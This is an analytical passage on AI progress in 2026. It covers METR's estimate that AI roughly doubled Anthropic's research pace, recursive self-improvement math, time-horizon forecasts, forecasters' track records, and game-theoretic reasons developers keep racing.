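The telecoms crash of 2001 and 2002 shows how such a boom can end. American companies had borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for internet traffic that grew more slowly than they expected. When lenders lost confidence, Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002 and WorldCom that July. Investors lost fortunes, but internet use kept growing, and new owners who had bought the cables for a fraction of their construction cost could sell capacity cheaply.

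Much of the fibre lay unused, whereas AI developers are short of computing power, so a sudden glut is less likely while demand holds. But fibre works for decades, while AI chips lose most of their value within years, so if a crash left cheap chips behind, developers would have to use them soon.

A shock would slow progress gradually. Existing chips would keep running, and companies with cash would probably finish sites that were nearly complete, but projects that relied on new loans could stop. If physical compute stopped growing while methods kept improving three- to sixfold a year, the last section's calculation gives a rise of about 6 to 7 ECI points a year instead of 14. That is roughly the pace before reasoning models, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow progress further.

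The number of competitors would probably fall sooner. Google and Meta can draw on advertising profits, and Anthropic has its cash and the proceeds from its listing. OpenAI looks more exposed, given its 2025 losses and missed target, and smaller developers may depend on a single funding round. A failed company's researchers and chips would go to the survivors, which could leave two or three developers with more computing power each. If fewer than three stayed near the frontier, or if the survivors stopped raising their spending on training, the race as defined here would be over, even though the best models would still be improving.

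## Is AI speeding up its own development?

Progress could stay fast even if money for new chips ran short, as long as AI models did enough of the research that makes each chip more useful. Developers already have models do much of their coding. The forecast of fast progress depends on how much this speeds up their research as a whole, and on whether the resulting better models speed it up again, a loop called recursive self-improvement.

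### What METR found inside Anthropic

Anthropic let METR study its internal records from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to assess whether AI was speeding up its own development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, headcount and AI use, and they interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, so it depended heavily on data the company supplied.

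METR mainly measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on it at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to passages quoted by thezvi. That interval covers the uncertainty in only one way of analysing the scores, and Lorica reports that other ways give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

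METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It had access to Anthropic's compute records, and compute growing at its usual rate can explain a steady rise in scores but not an accelerating one. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The 80% figure is a judgement based on all the evidence, not a calculation.

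If compute growth didn't change, better methods must explain the whole increase. In the figures used earlier, physical compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency three- to sixfold. For overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast, algorithmic progress would have to be about three times as fast, which means efficiency gains of at least 34-fold a year. Scher's estimates are that high, but they measure efficiency gains among followers catching up. Either Anthropic's algorithmic progress is remarkably fast, or AECI overstates the speedup.

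METR acknowledges that its estimate could be too high or too low. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two of METR's reasons why it could be too high: AECI measures tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. According to METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, the estimate could also be too low because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and AECI has sometimes understated gains in real-world impact.

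### What readers can't check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he calls the details commercially sensitive and promises a separate report from the company.

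Outsiders can therefore examine the AECI trend, but they have to trust METR on what is driving it and whether anything is about to slow it. One reason to trust METR is that it had thought a marked acceleration like this would be surprising, because research gets harder as it advances and progress depends on scaling compute. But METR also says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible readings, and that both its staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together.

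METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August understated the overall acceleration from AI, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The public report described a large speed-up that fell short of doubling the pace. A confidential version, which METR was allowed to read, gave a central estimate just below a doubling and said that more than a doubling seemed plausible, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

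### Why Anthropic's rate looks so much higher than OpenAI's

OpenAI keeps its own version of the index too, and its figures show nothing like a doubling:

| Index | Period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's AECI | Before late 2025 | about 15.5 |
| Anthropic's AECI | Since late 2025 | about 29 |
| OpenAI's version of the ECI | Since August 2025 | 16.4 |
| Epoch's ECI, all developers | Since late 2024 | 14 |

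*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* gives the OpenAI figure and adds that OpenAI's models score higher on the company's version than on Epoch's. The versions use different benchmarks, so their points may not be equivalent, but a gap between 29 and 16 is too large to dismiss for that reason alone.

Unreleased models explain little of the acceleration. METR had scores for three of them, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists as Models 2, 3 and 4, and whose training finished between July and October. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR got 1.9 after adding newer models. From a base of 15.5 points a year, those estimates give about 26 and 29 points a year.

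The choice of baseline can matter far more. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published AECI trends that placed the change in growth rate at different models. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that when the change was placed at Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. Placing it one model later, at Opus 4.6, gave 67.4 points a year, or 4.28 times the rate before the change. The second figure depended almost entirely on one good model released two months after Opus 4.6.

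Mythos is a larger kind of model than the Opus series, so some of the acceleration might be a one-time jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits the scores quite well, but a jump with no change of pace afterwards does not. This is one reader's exercise with few data points, but it suggests that 1.9 may be a somewhat high estimate of the continuing rate.

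When METR included other developers' models in the calculation, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

The mix of benchmarks also affects comparisons between companies. On Epoch's index, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. An index therefore favors Anthropic if it gives more weight to programming and OpenAI if it gives more to mathematics.

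The most serious challenge to METR's interpretation is that Anthropic may have had its speed-up later than OpenAI. A comment added in November 2026 to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) separates Epoch's scores by company. The 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models, which were the first to use large-scale reasoning training, while Anthropic's showed no change at the time. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025, and the change is visible in released models. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor. That similarity is odd if coding agents caused Anthropic's doubling, because agents were too weak to help when OpenAI sped up.

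OpenAI's figures support this challenge. Its researchers also use agents heavily, and by October the agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, up from 0.5. Yet the company's index shows no doubling. The main counterargument is that the benefit may not have reached the scores yet, because new models take months to develop and Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's agents were still doing less work than its people in June.

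OpenAI's pretraining results are slight evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* describes figures published by OpenAI, in which its models' pretraining loss hardly changed in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. The loss has since improved a great deal, and an unreleased model does better still. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of text.

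Part of Anthropic's lead in growth is therefore probably catching up, and part comes from differences in how each company measures. How much of the lead is due to AI-assisted research should become clearer in 2027. A company that is behind can improve faster than the frontier only until it catches up. Anthropic's models are now at or near the top of Epoch's index, so if the company keeps improving at its recent pace, the index's top score will have to start rising much faster than 14 points a year.

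### How 12 times the productivity becomes twice the progress

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff using its best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gives these answers very little weight, because staff gave them with little thought and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. METR had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample and framing in its May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic report, and warned that people are bad at judging such things. Even if the figure were right, it would not contradict METR's estimate of twofold progress.

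The main reason is that AI speeds up only part of the work. If a share *f* of the work runs *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Suppose that 80% of the work runs ten times faster. That part now takes 8% of the original time and the rest still takes 20%, so the whole job takes 28% of the original time and runs about 3.6 times faster. The work that didn't speed up now takes 71% of the total time, which is why OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to hold back progress more and more. Even if the 80% took no time, the whole job would run only five times faster. A 12-fold speed-up on 55% of the work is enough to double the overall pace.

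The formula also helps interpret Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September. The index estimates the share of the company's AI research that Claude leads under human supervision, which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. If that 26% is a share of working time and Claude's part took no time, research would run about 1.35 times as fast. For research to run twice as fast, most of the gain would have to come from Claude's help with the other 74%, and staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the index is weak as independent evidence. In a passage thezvi quotes, Todd projects from the trend that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, but six months of data is little support for a projection that far ahead.

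It is hard to tell from code output how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if the code is of equal quality, standard economic models all imply that researchers' effective output more than doubled. Some of his colleagues disagree. Commenters on Kwa's note point out that if research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and the other work took half of people's time, then they could only double their code output even if coding took no time at all. Under that assumption, an eightfold rise is possible only if coding used to take at least seven-eighths of their time. Much of the extra code is probably work that nobody would have bothered with when coding took more effort, so it has some value, but less per line.

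Experiments are the other brake, because they need computing power as well as people. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With research compute unchanged, 12 times the labour gives 12^0.55, or 3.9 times the progress in algorithms. On the figures used earlier, algorithms supply only about 40% to 53% of overall progress, and growth in physical compute supplies the rest. Making only algorithmic progress 3.9 times as fast therefore makes overall progress 2.2 to 2.5 times as fast. The match with METR's estimate is partly luck, given how poor the polls are, but the calculation shows that a large gain in individual productivity may lead to a much smaller gain in a company's results.

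OpenAI surveyed 101 people in its research organisation on what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. By Greenblatt's formula, losing that much headcount would cut research output by 25%, and losing that much computing power would cut it by 15%. Agents worth exactly that loss would make research 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast, far below what the Slack polls suggest. Respondents may have offered too few colleagues, because people also value colleagues for reasons other than output. Still, asking about a trade is better than asking for a multiplier, because people are less likely to exaggerate when they compare agents with something whose value they know.

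### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but Tadepalli's objection is about the compute used for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy more computing power to test their extra ideas, and some of the resulting progress is due to that added computing power. Under Greenblatt's formula, 55% of the gain comes from labour when labour and research compute grow in proportion. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives 44% for AI, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is under half.

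Anthropic's acceleration amounts to about 13.5 index points a year. AI would account for roughly 11 of those points on METR's estimate and six on Tadepalli's. The estimates differ partly over how to assign credit, since Anthropic might not have bought the extra compute if AI hadn't produced the extra ideas. The split between labour and compute matters for prediction because gains from labour can spread as fast as software, while gains from compute require chips. It also matters for regulation, and Tadepalli thinks it favours limits on research compute.

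At OpenAI, the ideas still come mostly from people. Researchers in post-training and safety said that people came up with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though models helped carry them out. Some pretraining researchers said they had worked out solutions jointly with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited it with important ideas.

### When would the loop sustain itself?

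A feedback loop can speed up research without making progress accelerate indefinitely. Suppose that AI models do all the research and the number of chips is fixed. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that progress then keeps accelerating only if *r* is greater than 1, where *r* is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles.

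The table follows three values of *r*, starting from a point where doubling the total takes a year.

| r | First doubling of research | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 months | 15 months | 18 months | 22 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

When *r* is below 1, progress slows because ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows. When *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, until something outside the feedback loop limits progress.

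Compute is the most often suggested candidate for that obstacle. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, 2026) cite several papers on compute bottlenecks and accept that these could dampen the acceleration, but they expect at least some speed-up. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling the AI workforce without adding research compute multiplies progress by 2^0.55, or 1.46, instead of 2. The loop then sustains itself only if *r* exceeds 1/0.55, or about 1.8.

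OpenAI's survey suggests that the required *r* is even higher, at about 2.4. If losing 30% of a team's compute hurts as much as losing 40% of its people, compute matters more than labour, with an exponent of about 0.59 against 0.41. These exponents are only rough, because they rest on two median answers to hypothetical questions. Better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need, which would lower the required *r*. But if some experiments must run at full scale, adding artificial researchers can't make up for a shortage of chips.

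METR saw no sign that compute, data or a shortage of better methods would stop progress within the next 12 months. It isn't confident in that finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues found that the loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. METR's result two months later suggests that AI is contributing more than many people had thought, but it doesn't overturn that finding, because a loop with an *r* well below 1 can still double the pace of algorithmic progress. Suppose that *r* is 0.5 and new chips double the amount of research every year. The chips alone would add half a doubling of efficiency a year. The better algorithms let the chips do more research, which adds a quarter of a doubling, then an eighth, and so on. The total is one doubling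 a year instead of a half, so algorithmic progress runs twice as fast and stays at that speed. With an *r* of two-thirds it would run three times as fast, which is about what METR's estimate for Anthropic requires.

A self-sustaining loop would make the rate of improvement keep rising, which the published trend doesn't show so far. Anthropic's estimate in April was 28.8 points a year, and the trend on METR's chart in November was about 29. That looks like a step up to a faster, steady pace, though the trend is still worth watching because METR says some growth rates have recently risen further. Developers can also deliberately weaken the loop, for instance by waiting before they let a new model do research.

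Progress could stay fast even if the loop doesn't sustain itself. Algorithmic progress would have to be 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast to make up for the compute slowdown considered earlier. METR's estimate implies that Anthropic has already far exceeded that speedup, while OpenAI's survey suggests a speedup of 1.2 to 1.3 times from agents there.

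## What do forecasters expect, and how good is their record?

Forecasts of when AI could take over AI research range from early 2027 to well into the 2030s. The forecasters mostly work from the same data, but they extend it in different ways, and some who seem to disagree are forecasting different things.

### Extending the trend

The simplest forecast assumes that time horizons will keep doubling at a constant rate. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of roughly 16 hours in May 2026. Reaching a working month (about 167 hours) would take 3.4 more doublings, and reaching a working year (2,000 hours) would take 7.

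| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | Press reports of METR's November update | May 2027 | June 2028 |
| 4.3 months | METR's fit to models since 2023 | July 2027 | November 2028 |
| 6.8 months | Close to the trend since 2019 | April 2028 | April 2030 |

Press reports give a figure of one working week for GPT-6 Astra in September. Starting from that figure instead would make the dates in the first two rows a month or two earlier and those in the last row about five months earlier.

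Errors in METR's human task times seem to affect its time horizons more than the doubling time. METR treats each task's human time as exact, even where it comes from only a few attempts or, because nobody completed the task, from a rough estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for those uncertainties, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's times are all too long or too short by as much as one engineer typically differs from another, every horizon shifts by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months on each date in the middle row. A more serious problem, which ErnestScribbler could not test for, is that the doubling time itself could be wrong if METR timed stronger engineers on the harder tasks.

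Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the claims made for language models, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026) that 50% success is a low bar and that there are no data for 95% or 99%. We can guess the 95% horizon from METR's curve, on which Mythos had an 80% horizon of about four hours and its odds of success halve each time a task doubles in length. Success at 80% means odds of 4 to 1 and success at 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the 95% horizon is 4/19 of four hours, or about 50 minutes. The table uses a doubling time of 4.3 months for METR's tasks and five months for OpenAI's own research tasks, as estimated earlier from OpenAI's success rates.

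| Tasks and success rate | Starting horizon | Reaches a working month |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% | 16 hours | July 2027 |
| METR's tasks, 80% | 4 hours | April 2028 |
| METR's tasks, 95% | 50 minutes | February 2029 |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 50% | 2 hours 13 minutes | May 2029 |

Changing the measure moves the date by 22 months, twice as much as switching between the fastest and slowest doubling times. Anyone who quotes a date for "month-long tasks" therefore needs to say which tasks and how often the model must succeed.

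Task length may also stop being a good measure of difficulty. Cotra points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, but they can divide a month's work fairly easily. Many large software projects may consist mostly of jobs that take a few weeks each. If so, agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some agents planning the work and others carrying it out. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself be a two-month task. But it might work for a surprisingly large class of projects, and progressing from month-long to year-long tasks would then be much easier than the first table implies.

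### Why different curves fit the same data

Suppose three forecasters draw curves through the same two points, a horizon of 15 minutes in May 2024 and 16 hours in May 2026. One assumes the horizon doubles every four months. The second assumes each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The third draws an S-shaped curve that flattens at 200 hours.

| Curve | May 2024 | May 2025 | May 2026 | May 2027 | May 2028 |
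|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 15 minutes | 2 hours | 16 hours | 128 hours | 1,024 hours |
| Faster than exponential | 15 minutes | 1.4 hours | 16 hours | 730 hours | 20 million hours |
| S-shaped | 15 minutes | 2.1 hours | 16 hours | 84 hours | 172 hours |

These curves are illustrations, not fits to METR's results, but they show why it is hard to tell from past results which curve progress is following. In the one past year where the curves differ, the highest value is 1.4 times the lowest, and METR's margin of error for a single model is often wider than that. A year into the future, the highest is almost nine times the lowest, and by August 2028 the second curve has reached infinity.

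A model that matched skilled people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon under METR's method, because there would be no length at which it started to fall behind. If AI ever gets that far, horizons must at some point grow faster than any exponential. We can't tell from this when the curve starts to bend upwards. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say they don't know what horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They add that disagreement about the bend can lead to very different predictions.

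The existing data only hint at a change in pace. When METR (2026) added its January estimates to its older ones, a straight line fitted the combined series slightly less well than before. Either a permanent step up to a faster pace or a pace that keeps increasing could cause this.

Forecasters need to know what is driving progress to choose between the curves. *METR Time Horizons*, the post that predicted a slowdown once reinforcement learning took a large share of computing budgets, gives three possible readings of the fast trend: the benchmarks could saturate without producing human-level AI, the pace could be temporary, or human-level AI could arrive in the late 2020s. A reader replied that 80% horizons had already returned to their earlier, slower slope after OpenAI's o3, which would fit the reading that the pace is temporary. The 50% horizons did not slow down in this way.

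Each cause should produce evidence beyond benchmark scores. If reinforcement learning has little room left to scale, it will take up a large and stable share of training budgets. A shortage of chips or power will show up in construction schedules, often a year or more ahead. If AI research were a self-sustaining loop, algorithmic progress would keep accelerating while research compute did not. Developers hold most of this information, so outside forecasters often have to extend a curve whose causes they can't see.

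Even a correct forecast of time horizons doesn't show when AI will change research. According to a calculation in the same post, from early 2026, models would have horizons of about six months by early 2028 if the fast pace held through 2027. The post's guess was that this would probably be enough to double the pace of a company's internal research. But when METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, reported horizons were about a week. Unless METR is badly wrong, the doubling came long before horizons were close to six months.

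### The case for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, became well known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025 in which AI automates its own development during 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will likely arrive in 2027. An AI counts as a SAR if a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

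The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Modest delays would change them little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using each better model for research would delay a SAR by about two months.

The group used several methods:

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
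| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of their own productivity gains | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model and keep the runs that match METR's finding | February 2027 |

This agreement is weaker than it looks because the methods share evidence. Several rest on figures from Anthropic or on what its staff say about themselves, and METR's report was the biggest influence on the forecasts. Lifland and colleagues infer from that report that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That follows if progress is 1.9 times its old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. The figure would be 1.4 using Tadepalli's lower estimate of AI's share, 44%. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano also find that faster growth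 in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

The February 2027 date deserves the least weight. Even with the settings of the group's most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, fewer than 4% of the full model's simulated futures had AI speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more by November 2026. The group kept only those runs and took the date from them. When what happens is that unlikely under a model, the model may be wrong, and the group says it couldn't reach strong conclusions about why its own had missed.

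In the median surviving run, AI already had the research judgement of a median researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that none of the evaluations that AI models designed was useful, or with OpenAI researchers' reports that people came up with all the main ideas behind GPT-6.2 Astra. When the group also required its forecasting model to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the forecast dates moved later.

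The straight-line method is harder to dismiss because it gives a date in 2027 if progress continues at the recent pace for another year, without accelerating further. Its weak point is again the assumption that the models' judgement will improve as quickly as their scores on checkable tasks.

Other forecasters moved in the same direction but not as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), thezvi puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He criticises people who treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility, and says plans should also work if it takes longer. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, sees a reasonable chance that a disaster will kill very large numbers of people within six months. Mother Jones reports that most of the AI safety community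 still thinks such extreme risks are a few years away.

### How much is a matter of definition?

Forecasts on public sites depend heavily on how the question is worded. Metaculus, where thousands of people enter predictions, has one question about "weakly general" AI and another about the first "general" AI. The second requires, among other things, a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. Software that replaced every AI researcher but couldn't control such a robot wouldn't qualify, so forecasters have reasonably expected the second milestone years after the first. A headline that gives either date as "when AGI arrives" omits most of the question's criteria.

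In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs large surveys and tournaments, asked its panel of AI experts how likely they thought different scenarios for 2030 were. On average they gave a 23% chance to the fastest scenario, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer, compresses years of research into days or weeks and writes prize-worthy novels. This standard is broad, roughly comparable to automating all white-collar work. AI Futures now gives that outcome a higher chance two to three years sooner. Differences in definition don't explain the gap, but part of it may be because the experts answered before the events of 2026.

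Definitions explain some of the spread between forecasts, but beliefs about the pace of progress explain more, and AI Futures' own forecasts show that those beliefs can change very quickly. In December 2025 the group's model put an automated coder, an AI that a company would choose over its human programmers, in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, according to 一色 in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. The easiest and hardest milestones were therefore about three years apart. Within a year the group was predicting a SAR, which is harder to build than an automated coder, four years before the old date for the coder.

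### Forecasts that were too slow

In January 2026, Cotra predicted what METR's 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. She withdrew the prediction within seven weeks, after Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours with ten months left in the year.

Her starting point was sound. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, which would reach 18 hours by December at the long-run pace of one doubling every seven months. She raised her forecast to 24 hours in case the recent trend was faster. If she had relied entirely on a four-month doubling time, she would have forecast about 47 hours. Her mistake was to give most of the weight to six years of slower growth, though that would have been right if the recent faster growth had been noise.

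Cotra's new forecast was a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year. If the reported 40 hours for September is right and the horizon doubles about every four months, it would reach about 80 hours by the end of December. Her forecast therefore looks somewhat high, although she said that METR might be unable to measure horizons that long.

People with no obvious stake in fast progress have underestimated it by much more. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI experts how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters, who have excellent records on other kinds of question, gave it a 2.3% chance, and the AI experts gave it 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. One surprise proves little, but both groups also underestimated progress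 on other AI benchmarks in the tournament.

### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027* is the best-known forecast of fast AI progress to be checked against events, and assessments of its accuracy differ widely. *Checking in on AI-2027* found in autumn 2025 that almost all of the scenario's predictions for the period up to August had come true by the end of September, about a month late. These predictions were the easiest to verify and were mostly about products and what they could do.

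The forecasters who wrote the scenario later graded its 2025 predictions and found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, an event two years away in the scenario would take about three years. Benchmark scores and data-centre construction raised the average considerably. The amount by which AI speeds up research, which drives the whole scenario, was only 17% of what they predicted.

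By November 2026 the same authors believed that this speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Naam thinks *AI 2027* was too optimistic by a factor of more than 100, based on the length of real research tasks that agents complete at OpenAI. Both comparisons could be accurate. In the scenario, AI had to handle tasks lasting months before it sped up research this much, and METR's estimate suggests that far shorter tasks were enough. But that estimate may be too high, in which case reality may still be behind the scenario on both the speed-up and task length.

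In 2025 Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI", roughly a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and able to work alone for weeks, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company some credit for making a prediction, tried to define it precisely enough to be proved wrong, and judged it unlikely to come true. With weeks or months left, it still looks unlikely. Current models are not close to that description, since OpenAI's researchers can trust them with fewer than half of their own two-to-four-hour tasks.

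### One forecaster, wrong in both directions

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, has been unusually open about his errors. Early in 2025 he thought that rapid growth in reinforcement learning might bring eight-hour horizons by that summer. GPT-5, released in August, had a horizon of only about three hours, so he lowered his estimate of the chance that research would be fully automated within a few years. Horizons passed eight hours in February 2026, about six months later than he had thought they might.

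He then found that he had underestimated AI models on one kind of programming work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that on jobs that are easy to check and need few new ideas, horizons were about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, rather than the four times he had expected. He also thought horizons on ordinary tasks inside AI companies were only two or three times shorter than METR's. The earlier rough comparison with OpenAI's figures suggests they were 14 to 18 times shorter, though differences in expertise may explain much of that gap.

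He expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

Greenblatt's record is a good reason not to judge forecasters on "AI progress" as a single quantity. He was too pessimistic about easily checked programming and, at the same time, probably too optimistic about everyday work in the same companies. Similarly, forecasters in general have mostly underestimated benchmark scores, while those who predicted the fastest progress have mostly expected agents to be able to work alone too early. The exception is the speed-up of research, which seems to have come earlier than nearly everyone expected, but the public evidence for it is also the weakest.

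Forecasters can also overcorrect. AI Futures moved its dates about four years later in 2025, then moved them earlier by a similar amount in 2026. Greenblatt lengthened his timelines a few months before horizons began to climb faster. Each revision was a reasonable response to new evidence, but a forecast that moves this far in under two years should have a range at least as wide as the change. That range should include 2027 for a SAR, but 2027 shouldn't be its centre while the case for that date depends so heavily on one redacted report about one company.

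The AI Futures straight-line method predicts a SAR between July and September 2027. Models would have to be supplying many of the main ideas for their successors well before then, so the forecast can be checked early. If researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic still say next summer that people come up with nearly all of those ideas, the forecast will look very doubtful, however long the time horizons on METR's chart have become.

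## Why do developers race?

Most of those forecasts assume that no developer deliberately slows down by much. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*). Their companies have continued to release better models. They may still be sincere, because a developer can want everyone to slow down and yet lose by slowing down alone. How long the race lasts depends on what each developer would do if its rivals slowed down.

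### Two games that look alike

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

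If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing down. A therefore races whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, when they would each have got 3 if both had slowed down.

Now suppose racing is less attractive, perhaps because a rushed system could cause a disaster that also ruins its developer. If racing alone is worth 2 and racing together is worth 1, the developers are in an assurance game.

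| Assurance game | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now prefers to slow down if B does, and to race if B races. If A thinks B will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 3*p* to A and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Slowing down is better for A if *p* is above one half.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer gains by racing even if it is certain its rival will slow down, so trust doesn't help and somebody has to change the payoffs. A penalty of more than 2 for racing would make slowing down the better choice whatever the rival does, and a penalty between 1 and 2 would turn the game into an assurance game. In the assurance game, developers don't need a penalty, but they need to see what their rivals are doing. Amodei proposes verifying commitments through outside evaluators with access like an employee's,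 which would help developers see this.

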